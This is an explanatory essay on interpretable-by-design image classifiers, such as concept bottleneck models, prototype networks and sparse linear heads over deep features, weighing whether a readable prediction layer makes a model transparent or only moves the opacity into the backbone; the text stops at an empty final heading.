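# Readable prediction layers on opaque deep features, and whether they make a model transparent

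## How a readable head is attached to a deep network

A deep neural network that sorts photographs passes an image's pixels through many layers of arithmetic and ends with a score for every possible label. The layers hold millions of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can follow how they turn a given image into scores. Since the late 2010s, researchers have built many networks whose last stage a person can follow. They put a small layer on top of the large network, with units that have names (such as "crested head"), point to stored example pictures, or add up a few separate terms. Researchers call such models interpretable by design, or inherently or intrinsically interpretable, as opposed to post-hoc methods, which try to explain a finished network from outside. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) defines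 a method as intrinsic if its readable components lie on the path of computation, so that changing one of them directly changes the output.

The designs differ a good deal in detail but nearly all share one layout, which Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, write as three functions applied one after the other:

ŷ = h(g(f(x)))

Here x is the input, such as a colour photograph 224 pixels square, which is a block of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The backbone, or feature extractor, f is the deep network that turns those numbers into a vector or grid of new ones, z = f(x). Each entry of z is a feature learned in training, with no predefined meaning. The interpretable layer g converts z into a list p = g(z) whose entries are supposed to mean something to a person, such as the presence of a concept or the resemblance to a stored picture. The readable head h then turns p into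 one score per label, usually by a weighted sum, and the model outputs the label with the highest score. The hat on ŷ distinguishes the prediction from the true label y.

In *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024) find that nearly every deep model that classifies by stored examples has the same structure. The backbone can be almost any image network. Builders usually take one that somebody else has trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and train it further on their own task.

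### The bird photographs

Many of the experiments on these models use one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB for short. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *CUB 200 2011*, collected 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species through Flickr's image search and showed each one to several workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to filter out bad ones. Every photograph comes with a box around the bird, the positions of 15 body parts, and yes-or-no marks for 312 attributes in 28 groups (15 of the attributes are belly colours). TensorFlow's catalogue lists 5,994 training photographs and 5,794 test photographs, or about 30 training photographs per species. Caltech advises caution on the dataset's page about using backbones pretrained on ImageNet, because the CUB test set may overlap with ImageNet's training photographs.

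The attribute labels are noisy. Each came from a single crowdworker who was not a birder, and where one worker chose a red belly, another chose a rufous one. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore took a majority vote within each species, so that if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, all crows get black wings. They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, which left 112. The vote matters for reading later results because a bird's species then determines all 112 of its labels, and the training set contains at most 200 different lists of attributes. A male and a female of one species get the same list even where their plumage differs, and a bird half hidden behind a branch gets the same list as one in full view.

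### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts and then computes the label from those predictions alone. Koh and colleagues trace the idea to 2009 work on recognising faces and animals, which end-to-end networks soon surpassed in accuracy. They convert an existing network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a penalty that trains each unit to predict its concept. Annotators have to supply the concepts only for the training images.

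Training involves two losses, a loss being a number that measures how wrong the model is. The concept loss compares each predicted score pⱼ with the annotated value cⱼ, and the label loss compares the output of h with the true species. In independent training, f and g learn from the concept loss, while h learns separately from the annotated concepts and receives a predicted score for the first time when the model is in use. Sequential training also fits f and g first, but then fits h on the scores that they produce. Joint training adjusts all three functions at once to minimise

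label loss + λ × concept loss

where λ is a positive number that the builder picks. As λ shrinks towards zero the model turns into an ordinary network with no concepts, and as it grows without limit the result approaches the sequential model. Under joint training the label loss reaches back into f and g, and can bend the concept scores towards whatever helps to separate the species. That is one way in which leakage can arise, meaning information in a predicted concept score beyond what the true value of the concept contains.

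On CUB, Koh and colleagues measured an error of 17.5 per cent for a standard network, 19.9 for the joint bottleneck (with λ at 0.01), 24.0 for the independent one and 24.3 for the sequential one. The concept predictions were wrong only 3 to 3.4 per cent of the time. This is a little less impressive than it looks, because absent concepts outnumber present ones by about nine to one, so a model that marked every concept absent would be wrong only about a tenth of the time.

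It is still unsettled which scheme is better. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) says that independent training gives the closest match between scores and human meaning, but that h learns from clean annotations and then has to work with noisy predictions. Koh and colleagues' figures show this drawback on one of their two tasks. In grading knee arthritis from x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, the independent model had a typical error of 0.435, against 0.418 for the sequential one. On the bird task, the difference between the two was within the noise.

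### One prediction, term by term

With a linear head, the score of species i is an offset plus a weighted sum of the concept scores:

scoreᵢ = bᵢ + wᵢ₁p₁ + wᵢ₂p₂ + … + wᵢₖpₖ

Suppose a head uses only four concepts to distinguish two species, the northern cardinal and the scarlet tanager. Both birds are red, but the cardinal has a crest and a thick conical bill, while the tanager has black wings. The second column below shows the concept scores that f and g produced for one photograph, on a scale from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). All the numbers below are invented.

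| Concept | Score p | Cardinal weight | Cardinal term | Tanager weight | Tanager term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red breast | 0.95 | 2.0 | 1.90 | 2.0 | 1.90 |
| Black wing | 0.10 | −1.5 | −0.15 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| Crested head | 0.80 | 3.0 | 2.40 | −2.0 | −1.60 |
| Cone-shaped bill | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.70 | −0.5 | −0.35 |
| Offset b | | | −1.00 | | −1.00 |
| Total | | | 3.85 | | −0.75 |

The cardinal leads by 4.60 points. Converting the scores into probabilities in the usual way (raising e to the power of each score, then dividing each result by their total) gives it 99 per cent. The table shows that the crest adds 4.00 points to the lead and the bill 1.05, while the slight trace of black in the wing takes away 0.45. The red breast doesn't affect the lead because it adds 1.90 to both species.

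A user who can see that the bird has no crest can carry out an intervention, which means replacing a concept score with a chosen value and observing how the output changes. Setting the crest score to 0 lowers the cardinal's score to 1.45 and raises the tanager's to 0.85, so the cardinal still leads, but with a probability of only about 65 per cent. This calculation needs no approximation. The table does not show why the crest score was 0.80. A crest, the bird's colour or a garden feeder in the background may have produced it, and the head's arithmetic would be the same in each case.

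In Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models, h receives the raw concept scores, before the step that squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1, so the entries in a real table could be any size. When they trained a joint model whose head received probabilities instead, its error rose from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent, but correcting its concepts by hand worked better. A bottleneck also does not by itself make the head readable. For the knee x-rays, the same group used a small three-layer network as h, which has no table of this kind. When they replaced it with a linear layer, the model graded about as well as before, but corrections to the concepts helped it less, and they could not explain why.

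### Prototype networks

A prototype network replaces the names with pictures. It scores an input by how close its learned features are to those of stored training examples, or of parts of them. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the model that most later prototype networks build on. Its backbone consists of the convolutional layers of a standard image network and two small extra ones. The backbone turns a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of cells, each holding a vector of 128, 256 or 512 learned features. The grid preserves the photograph's layout, so the builders treat each cell as representing a patch of the image.

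The layer g stores prototypes, vectors of the same length as those in the cells. Chen and colleagues gave each species ten of them, which makes 2,000 for CUB. To compare a prototype with a cell, the model takes the squared distance d² between the two vectors (subtract entry by entry, square, add up) and converts it into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the value finite when the distance is zero. The similarity is close to 0 for a distant cell, about 0.7 at d² = 1 and about 4.6 at d² = 0.01 (if ε is negligible), so it rises steeply as a cell gets very close to the prototype. Each prototype produces 49 similarities, one per cell, and g keeps only the largest. The entry pⱼ therefore measures how well the best-fitting patch in the photograph matches prototype j. The 49 values can be enlarged to the size of the photograph to make a heat map of where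 the match lies.

The head h is again a weighted sum. In Chen and colleagues' example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 against a stored prototype of a woodpecker's head and 4.392 against one of a wing. With a weight of 1 each, these two matches would add 10.891 points to the woodpecker's total. The species' other prototypes add their own weighted scores, the totals for the other 199 species are calculated the same way, and the model predicts the species with the highest total.

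Training runs in three steps, and a review from 2025, *This looks like what?*, still presents ProtoPNet through them:

1. The backbone and the prototypes learn together while the head stays fixed, with a weight of 1 from each prototype to its own species and −0.5 to every other. Besides the classification error, the loss has a cluster term, which pulls at least one patch of each training photograph towards some prototype of the right species, and a separation term, which pushes patches away from the prototypes of wrong species.
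2. In the projection step, each prototype gives way to the nearest patch vector from a training photograph of the same species. From then on every prototype is the feature vector of an actual patch, and the builders can show that patch to a user.
3. With everything else frozen, the head's weights are fitted afresh under a penalty that drives the links between a prototype and other species towards zero. The score then rests mainly on likeness to the species' own examples, and little on unlikeness to those of others.

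Projection alters the model after it has learned, which might make its predictions worse. Chen and colleagues prove that it leaves a correct and confident prediction unchanged as long as the prototypes move only a short way, which the cluster term encourages. The user sees a prototype only indirectly, as the smallest rectangle around the pixels in the top 5 per cent of the enlarged heat map.

On photographs cropped to the bird, ProtoPNet's accuracy on six backbones ranged from 2.9 points above to 3.5 points below that of the same network without prototypes. On full photographs, the three backbones that Chen and colleagues tried lost 4.4 to 5.8 points, so CUB accuracies from different papers are comparable only where the cropping is the same.

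Later models keep the same basic design but change some of its components. Baniecki and Biecek describe ProtoViT as using a vision transformer as its backbone and measuring the angle between vectors, whereas ProtoPNet measures distance. PIP-Net allows only positive weights in the head. Saralajew and colleagues, who compared about a dozen of these architectures, judge most of the changes incremental and note that some recent designs omit the projection onto training patches.

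### Linear and additive heads over learned features

It is also possible to do without both names and stored pictures. An additive head produces a sum of terms, each of which depends on one feature:

score = b + s₁(z₁) + s₂(z₂) + … + s_K(z_K)

Each s is a curve in a single variable, and if all the curves are straight lines, the head is a linear layer. The form comes from statistics, where it is called a generalized additive model. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network for each curve and applied the resulting model to tables of hospital and credit data. Because each term depends only on its own variable, a plot of the curve shows exactly what the model does with that variable. They note in a footnote that additive and linear models are interpretable only if their features are. A table of patients easily meets this condition because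 its columns are things like age. When the head is attached to a backbone, its variables are learned features, and somebody has to find out what each of them responds to.

In one sense, every ordinary image classifier already has a readable head. The last layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, is a linear map from 2,048 learned features to the labels, so each score is a sum of 2,048 terms. Interpretable versions shorten that sum enough for a person to follow it. A recent example is the Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model (QPM), the starting point for *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026). QPM's weights are all 0 or 1, and a class typically uses at most five features, so a bird's score for a species is typically the sum of at most five numbers. To build a QPM, researchers train a dense network, solve an optimisation problem that selects a small set of features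 and assigns them to classes, and then continue training with the assignments frozen. There are fewer features than classes, so different species have to share them. Nobody names the features beforehand, and any names they get later come from looking at the images that activate them.

Self-explaining neural networks, which Gao and colleagues count among the same transparent designs, also output a sum of concept values times coefficients, but the network computes the coefficients for each input instead of using a fixed table of weights. One can read the sum for a single photograph, but the rule that set its coefficients is inside the network. Researchers have also built concept bottlenecks into language models. Some of these models add an explicit bypass that lets information reach the output without passing through the named concepts, so h(g(f(x))) is no longer the whole model.

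### Where the parameters sit

A count for one illustrative case gives an idea of the proportions. PyTorch, the software library that distributes a standard copy of ResNet-50, lists 25,557,032 parameters for it. Its original last layer, which sorts images into 1,000 categories, accounts for 2,048 × 1,000 weights and 1,000 offsets, and taking that layer off leaves a backbone of about 23.5 million. A linear head from 112 concepts to 200 species has 112 × 200 = 22,400 weights, about 0.1 per cent of the backbone. The layer g between them, a linear map from 2,048 features to 112 concepts, adds some 229,000, or one per cent. (Koh and colleagues used a different backbone, Inception-v3, for their birds, so these are not the figures of their model.)

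A ProtoPNet head for the same birds has more weights, 2,000 prototypes × 200 species = 400,000, but the last training step pushes 398,000 of them towards zero and leaves one substantial weight per prototype. A QPM head would have at most 1,000 weights equal to 1, five for each species.

Given p, a reader can calculate the score of any species by hand, rank the terms, and work out how changing any entry would have changed the score. These calculations are exact for all three families as long as the head is a weighted sum or a sum of plotted curves. It is harder to see how the network computed p from the photograph. In the concept model, g is as linear as h, but its inputs are 2,048 unnamed numbers, so a reader learns little from its weights. In ProtoPNet, the similarity formula fits on one line, but it uses the distance between vectors that f computed and does not explain why f put two patches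 close together. One can test the scores in p from outside, by comparing them with annotations or by altering the photograph, but cannot at present read them off the weights as one reads the head. The head's share of the parameters does not measure its share of the decision. A head of 22,400 weights may contribute much or hardly anything to telling species apart, depending on how far the backbone has already separated them.

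Researchers disagree about whether a readable head makes such a model transparent. Some say it does, because anyone can check the steps that lead from p to the label. Chen and colleagues claim a "transparent reasoning process" for ProtoPNet in this sense, and their co-author Cynthia Rudin has made the general case for models of this kind. A second view is relocation of opacity, the claim that the unexplained computation remains but sits earlier in the model, in the backbone. Baniecki and Biecek, for example, call the interpretability of prototype networks superficial because it relies on "opaque latent representations". A third view is that the head provides limited transparency, whose scope its builders must state and measure. Saralajew and colleagues call deep prototype networks "partially interpretable" at best.

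## The case that a readable head makes the decision transparent

The view that a readable head is enough grew out of dissatisfaction with post-hoc explanation, which often fits a second, simpler model to imitate the deep network. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should abandon this practice and use models that supply their own explanations. Most of her examples use tabular data, such as criminal records, but she extends the argument to photographs through ProtoPNet.

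### Rudin's argument

She first argues that if an explanation matched the original model on every input, it would be a readable version of that model, and nobody would need the original. A separate explanation must therefore differ from the model on some inputs. One that agrees with it on 90 per cent of cases is wrong on the other 10 per cent, and a defendant cannot tell whether their own case is among them.

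Even if two models give the same outputs, they can calculate them differently. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to it, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a program that used only those two could produce the same pattern. The linear model might then reproduce the scores quite well but misstate how COMPAS calculated them.

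Some explanations that don't imitate the model leave out too much. A saliency map marks the pixels that influenced an output but doesn't show how the model used them. Rudin gives two such maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

She argues that a prototype layer avoids these problems because the similarities that a user reads are the numbers that the prediction layer adds up, or in her words "the actual computations of the model". The similarities also differ from one label to another. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against a stored prototype of its own species' head and 1.447 against one of a Brewer's sparrow's head, and both scores go into the totals. The same reasoning applies to a concept bottleneck, because its concept scores are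 the prediction layer's only input.

An explanation has causal faithfulness if it correctly predicts how the output changes when someone changes the variable it cites. A weighted sum guarantees this by design. It does not guarantee semantic faithfulness, which requires that the picture or name attached to a variable correctly describes what the variable encodes.

Rudin grants that computer vision has no clear definition of interpretability, and she proposes a standard, rather than a proof, based on how people explain visual judgements to each other. Experts point to parts of an image and say why those parts matter, and a network that compares parts produces explanations of the same form. An ornithologist who points to a sparrow's throat cannot say how her brain picked it out, so a standard based on her practice would not require an explanation of the network's backbone. I think this is the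 view's strongest answer to the objection that the backbone is opaque, though it assumes that the network's parts are the parts a person would recognise.

Rudin denies that readable models must be less accurate, and the argument would matter less in practice if they always were. On records from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicts arrests about as well as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. She suggests that accurate, readable models might be common because limited data often allow many different models of nearly equal accuracy, which she calls a Rashomon set, and a large set probably contains some that people can read.

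Images are harder than tables. According to AIhub's *AAAI2022 invited talk Cynthia Rudin on interpretable machine learning* (2022), Rudin considers neural networks the only technique that currently works for raw data. The remaining readable option is a deep network with a constrained final stage, and the evidence on whether the constraint reduces accuracy is mixed. Single ProtoPNets were mostly a little less accurate than ordinary networks. Chen and colleagues reached 84.8 per cent accuracy on cropped bird photographs by adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets. This matched some of the best networks of the time, but it gives a reader three times as many prototypes to look through. On the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues found that the joint and sequential bottlenecks had a smaller typical error than a standard network, 0.418 against 0.441.

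### What the projection step guarantees

Projection replaces each prototype with the feature vector of a real training patch, so when we say the model compared this patch with that one, this is literally true of their vectors. An earlier prototype network instead used a decoder, a second network that draws a picture from a vector, to visualize its prototypes, but the decoder failed to produce realistic pictures from natural photographs.

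The theorem that Chen and colleagues prove concerns the price of moving the prototypes. Take a photograph that the model classified correctly beforehand, and let m′ be the number of prototypes per species and δ a number between 0 and 1 that governs how far they may move. Under the theorem's conditions, the right species' score falls by at most Δ and any other species' score rises by at most Δ, where

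Δ = m′ × log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

The prediction therefore survives if the leading score was at least 2Δ ahead of the runner-up.

The theorem's conditions are fairly demanding. With δ at 0.5, a prototype of the right species may move by at most 22 per cent of its distance to the nearest patch in the photograph, and the squared distance d² to that patch may not exceed 0.5. Prototypes of other species may move by at most 18 per cent of that distance, less a small constant. The move must also leave the nearest patch unchanged, and the head's weights must be exactly 1 for a prototype's own species and 0 for the rest. In the first round of training, the weights to other species are still −0.5 when projection happens, so the theorem does not strictly apply to that round.

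With ten prototypes per species, 2Δ is always at least about 13.9 (assuming the logarithm is natural). A lead of that size corresponds to odds of roughly a million to one between the top two species. The theorem does not guarantee that predictions with smaller leads stay the same, but they may, since the bound describes a worst case and stays above zero even when the prototypes hardly move.

Chen and colleagues infer that two image patches contain a similar concept when the distance between their vectors is small, although that distance does not measure what a person would see. They support the inference by inspecting examples. The three prototypes nearest to a photograph of a Florida jay all showed wings, and all three matched the bird's wing. The patches nearest to another prototype all showed heads of black-footed albatrosses. Chen and colleagues report that this pattern generally holds,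 and that prototypes whose nearest patches come from a mixture of species usually show background and can be pruned automatically. They did not measure how often a prototype's matches share a recognisable concept, and later human studies found prototypes that misled people.

### Correcting concepts by hand

Interventions on concept bottlenecks provide a more practical test. Koh and colleagues simulated an expert correcting the concept scores by having a program replace them with the annotated values. For the knee x-rays, they corrected ten concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, in a fixed order chosen on separate data. Correcting two reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, as one would expect, since its head had learned from annotated values.

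The task suits the method unusually well because radiologists use the same findings when they assign the grade. Most of the corrections came from a single radiologist's reading. Koh and colleagues take the result as a hint that a radiologist and the model together might outperform either alone, but no radiologist used the system, and they say a firm conclusion would need more careful human studies.

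For the birds, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and only where the photograph showed that part. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after several groups were corrected, partly because they picked the groups at random. They call these results optimistic because the simulated expert makes no mistakes and all birds of a species share one list of attributes. Because the list is shared, each correction also gives the model a clue to the species. In one x-ray model whose training gave the concepts very little weight, corrections made the grades slightly worse.

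An intervention of this kind changes only a variable in the model, not anything in the world. Koh and colleagues imagine a model that grades arthritis partly by swelling. Correcting its swelling score could improve the grade even if making a healthy knee swell would never cause arthritis. The transparency claim is about how the model uses the score, and Rudin uses the word "explanation" in the same sense.

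Koh and colleagues also compared the bottleneck with a separate explanation of a standard network. They trained linear probes, simple models that predict each concept from the network's internal activations. On the x-rays, the probes' predictions had an average correlation of 0.72 with the annotations, compared with 0.84 for the bottleneck. On the birds, the probes were wrong 9 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for the bottleneck. Even an accurate probe would not allow the same interventions, because nobody knows how to alter the activations so that only one concept changes.

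Some evidence suggests that the named layer affects what the backbone learns. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and placed each species against its own type of background for training, then reassigned the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misclassified 62.7 per cent of the test birds, while the bottleneck models misclassified between 48.2 and 49.6 per cent. Because several species share a concept, each concept had appeared against several backgrounds in training, so the background predicted concepts less reliably than it predicted species. The protection was partial, as concept errors still rose to about 7 per cent, roughly twice their usual rate.

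### Shorter sums

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, isolated the effect of the head. They left a trained backbone untouched and replaced its dense final layer, in which every learned feature has a weight for every class, with a sparse one. To fit it they minimised

prediction error + λ × [(1 − α)/2 × Σβ² + α × Σ|β|]

where the β are the head's weights, λ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and α divides it between the two sums. The sum of absolute values pushes many weights to exactly zero. From the series of heads that different values of λ produce, they chose the sparsest one within 5 per cent of the best validation accuracy.

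For each ImageNet class, about 20 of the 2,048 features were enough for an accurate head. To test whether the largest weights accounted for the decisions, Wong and colleagues kept only the top ten features for images and the top five for text. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

| Task | Dense head | Dense, top features only | Sparse head | Sparse, top features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
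| ImageNet objects | 74.03 | 58.46 | 72.24 | 69.78 |
| Ten types of scene | 83.30 | 83.60 | 77.40 | 77.40 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 91.51 | 53.10 | 90.37 | 90.37 |
| Toxic comments | 83.33 | 55.35 | 82.47 | 82.33 |

The sentiment figures show why an ordinary linear layer is a poor explanation even though its arithmetic is exact. The dense head did little better than guessing with only its five largest weights, so a reader who looked at just those would have learned almost nothing about its decisions. On the scenes, sparsity lowered accuracy by nearly six points, and the dense head did as well with ten features as with all of them. But the dense head still reached 81.2 per cent without those ten, while the sparse head fell to chance.

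To test whether people could follow the shorter sums, Wong and colleagues recruited workers on Mechanical Turk. Each task showed pictures representing five randomly chosen features that the head used for an unnamed class, along with their weights. The worker then had to pick which of three photographs the model gave the highest probability for that class. Across 1,000 tasks, workers were right 63.02 per cent of the time with the sparse head and 35.61 per cent with the dense one. Guessing would give 33.33 per cent. Both heads used the same backbone, so the improvement came from the choice of features and weights.

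A second experiment looked for spurious correlations, patterns in an object's surroundings that the model uses to recognise the object. Workers saw photographs from two classes that strongly activated the same feature, and described any pattern the photographs shared. They found a shared pattern in 20 per cent more cases with the sparse head, but judged a smaller share of those patterns spurious. Wong and colleagues then added some of the patterns to photographs. A chain-link fence could make the sparse model output "ballplayer", and water could make it output "snorkel".

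They found a similar fault in a language model that its developers had trained not to associate mentions of religion, nationality or sexuality with toxicity. When the model had a sparse head, such mentions made up 43 per cent of the words associated with its features for *non*-toxic comments. Adding "christianity" to toxic sentences changed the sparse model's classification to non-toxic 74.4 per cent of the time. The same edit changed the classification 62.2 per cent of the time in the original model with its dense head, so the original shared the fault that the sparse version had exposed.

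The workers could also help diagnose errors by recognising a visible cause for many of them. In over 30 per cent of the sparse ImageNet model's mistakes, setting a single feature to zero corrected the prediction. Wong and colleagues showed workers a misclassified photograph with a picture of the top feature for the wrong class, without naming either class. Workers said the feature matched the photograph in 70.70 per cent of cases, against 16.63 per cent for a random feature.

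All these tests depend on pictures or lists of words that represent the features, which Wong and colleagues produced with post-hoc tools. One of these tools, LIME, fits a simple surrogate model around particular inputs, the kind of approximation Rudin objects to. A reader therefore knows the exact weights in the sum but only approximately what the weighted features represent. For their main illustrations, Wong and colleagues used networks trained to resist small adversarial changes to the input, because pictures of an ordinary network's features are often hard to interpret.

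### Editing a prototype network

If people can identify a bad prototype, they should be able to remove it. This used to require retraining, which could take days over several rounds of feedback. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish et al., 2025) presents Proto-RSet, which reduces the wait to seconds. It takes a trained ProtoPNet, holds the backbone and prototypes fixed, and calculates which heads would do nearly as well as the best one.

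With everything else fixed, the training loss ℓ depends only on the head's weights w and has a single lowest value, at w\*. Near that point, Donnelly and colleagues approximate it by

ℓ(w) ≈ ℓ(w\*) + ½ (w − w\*)ᵀ H (w − w\*)

where the matrix H describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. The heads whose loss stays below a chosen limit then fill an ellipsoid around w\*. Removing a prototype means requiring its weight to be zero, which cuts a flat slice through the ellipsoid, and any head in the slice meets the request. If the slice misses the ellipsoid, the program reports that the model cannot lose that prototype and stay within the limit. The remaining weights often shift in response. In one example, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of a fairly different one.

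For a user study, Donnelly and colleagues added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each species, and trained a ProtoPNet that came to rely on them. They asked 31 people recruited online to use Proto-RSet to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. The participants removed 80.8 prototypes on average and finished in 33.6 minutes, of which computation took 2.1. ProtoPDebug, an earlier method that retrains the network, needed 93.7 minutes of computation for the same removals. Accuracy fell by 0.5 points with Proto-RSet. It rose by 0.8 points with ProtoPDebug, but with a standard deviation of 10.4 points, so some of those models became much worse. Refitting only the head under a penalty took 8.4 minutes and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, but in other trials this approach left some weight on prototypes it was supposed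 to remove.

The participants knew what fault to look for, and a bright square is easy to spot, so the study measures how fast people can correct a known problem more than how well they discover an unknown one. A trial on skin lesions came closer to ordinary use. Donnelly and colleagues found that ten of the model's 21 prototypes ignored the lesion or duplicated another prototype. They removed nine, and accuracy went from 70.4 to 71.0 per cent. Proto-RSet indicated that the tenth could not be removed, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy dropped to 57.9 per cent. The readable head showed that the model depended on a prototype that looked medically irrelevant, but editing the head could not remove that dependence.

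### What its defenders concede

Rudin describes transparency as a spectrum, from models in which a person understands how all the variables jointly relate to models with only light constraints on their form. In lecture slides on the website of her university, Duke, she lists the disentanglement of neural networks, both with and without supervision, among the field's "grand challenges". Disentangling a network means arranging its learned features so that each one carries a single concept and no other feature carries information about that concept. Rudin and her co-authors consider even partial disentanglement without supervision an open problem. A prototype network can therefore meet her standard for explaining a decision while its backbone still mixes concepts in ways that nobody can separate.

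Her group's position had not changed much by 2025. Donnelly and colleagues write that prototype networks let users verify a model's reasoning. They also describe the backbone as typically "an extremely complicated, non-convex function", but this is to explain why they cannot compute the full set of good ProtoPNets and must hold the backbone fixed, so it concerns computation more than legibility. They acknowledge "standing concerns" about how interpretable ProtoPNets are, but leave them to future versions of the model. They expect Proto-RSet to apply to those versions too.

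## The case that the opacity has only moved

Critics of these models accept that the head's arithmetic is exact. They object that it starts too late, because the backbone may have recognised the bird before the head receives any scores. They usually make the point in a sentence or two, and it is easier to test as a list of steps:

1. To explain a decision, one has to explain the whole path from the input to the output.
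2. Reading the head explains only the step from the scores to the output.
3. The scores come from a computation in the backbone that nobody has explained.
4. Therefore, reading the head does not explain the decision.

The conclusion follows if "explain" means the same thing throughout, but each of the three premises faces a serious objection.

### Explaining the whole path

Older language models that combine attention with a recurrent network show why the whole path might matter. In these models, attention is a weighted sum of intermediate vectors, one for each word, and researchers often read the weights as the importance of the words. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that this doesn't work, even though the sum itself is readable. The recurrent network that produces the vectors is opaque, and it can mix information from different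 words or move it from one position to another. In "the film was not good", for example, the vector at "good" may also carry the "not", so a large weight there would not show that the word "good" mattered.

The main objection is that the premise sets a higher standard for models than we set for people. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that humans have none of the kinds of transparency he defines for models, and that we may make decisions by one process and explain them by another. Defenders of readable heads can add that every explanation leaves something unexplained.

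The prediction layer is enough to explain why the model preferred the cardinal given a crest score of 0.80, but not why it called this photograph a cardinal. A garden feeder in the photograph, rather than a crest, might have produced that score.

People don't always need an answer to the second question. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, describes mathematicians who trained a network to predict an algebraic property of knots from their geometry. The network was right about 78 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing, and its predictions depended mostly on three geometric quantities. The mathematicians used those three to form a conjecture, which they then had to justify by other means, so the network's opacity did no harm. Duede thinks opacity does matter when the output is the finding or the basis of a high-stakes decision. The premise is therefore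 strongest in courts and hospitals, the settings for which Rudin recommends readable models.

### What reading the head explains

The readable prediction layer covers only the last step of the model's computation, and it may not explain even that step. Lipton calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A linear model whose inputs are "heavily engineered features" fails this test, however simple its sum. Lipton had hand-made features in mind, and he contrasts them with the raw inputs of deep networks, which have meaning by themselves. His remark applies more strongly to learned features, because someone who engineers a feature by hand at least knows how it is computed.

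Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, give three reasons why ordinary linear regression is interpretable. Its inputs are tied to observations, each coefficient shows how much its input contributes, and the contributions add up without interfering with each other. A linear head on a deep backbone keeps the coefficients and the addition, but its inputs are no longer tied to observations in the same way. A reader can see that feature 1,204 added 2.4 points to the score but not what that feature represents.

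Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, contrast this loss of interpretability with the difficulty of reading a very large decision tree. A program can make the tree understandable again by extracting short rules from it. But they write that a sparse linear model trained on complex learned features loses its interpretability, and that further reasoning about the model helps little.

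Training with a readable layer can improve the backbone's features, but it does not explain how the backbone calculates them. Koh and colleagues' bottlenecks coped better with swapped backgrounds than a standard network did, so training on named concepts had evidently changed what the backbone learned.

### Where the scores come from

The scores are also partly explained. Workers in the study by Wong and colleagues could recognise patterns in pictures of learned features, and anyone with annotations can check a bottleneck's concept scores. However, researchers can make the same kinds of picture for a network without a readable head. Baniecki and Biecek accept prototypes as a useful tool for analysing a network after training, much as one would analyse an ordinary image network, but see no additional guarantee in them. Annotations test whether a score is right, but the backbone can produce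 the right score for the wrong reason.

Madsen and colleagues discuss neural module networks, which answer a question by assembling small networks into a program such as find-max-num(filter(find())). The program is easy to read, but each module is an opaque network, and there is little guarantee that the module named "filter" does any filtering. There is also some direct evidence that the early stage, which extracts the concepts, is the weak one. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) reports that small changes to the input altered the concepts a model extracted while leaving its output the same, and recommends making that stage more stable.

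These objections weaken the conclusion but do not refute it. If explaining a decision means explaining all of it, a readable head does not explain the decision. It may still explain part of it, and the argument as stated does not show that this part is worthless.

### Ordinary classifiers already have such a head

Another argument is that the networks everyone calls opaque also end in a linear layer. Wong and colleagues describe deep networks in general as a "deep feature extractor" followed by a linear "decision layer". If a readable last layer were enough to make a model transparent, ResNet-50 would be transparent, which hardly anyone on either side believes.

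*Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer* (2025) introduces a sparse head over deep features, calls those features "high-level concepts", and says that they fully determine the model's behaviour. The 2,048 features of ResNet-50 also fully determine its output, so this property does not by itself make a model transparent.

The natural reply is that people can read 20 terms but not 2,048. Workers in Wong and colleagues' study predicted the model's choices much better from the sparse head than from the dense one. Shortening the sum therefore helped, so the argument from ordinary classifiers cannot show that all heads are equally uninformative. It does show that the linear form alone cannot distinguish transparent models from opaque ones. If the length of the sum is what matters, the shortest possible sum ought to be the most transparent.

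### The identity head

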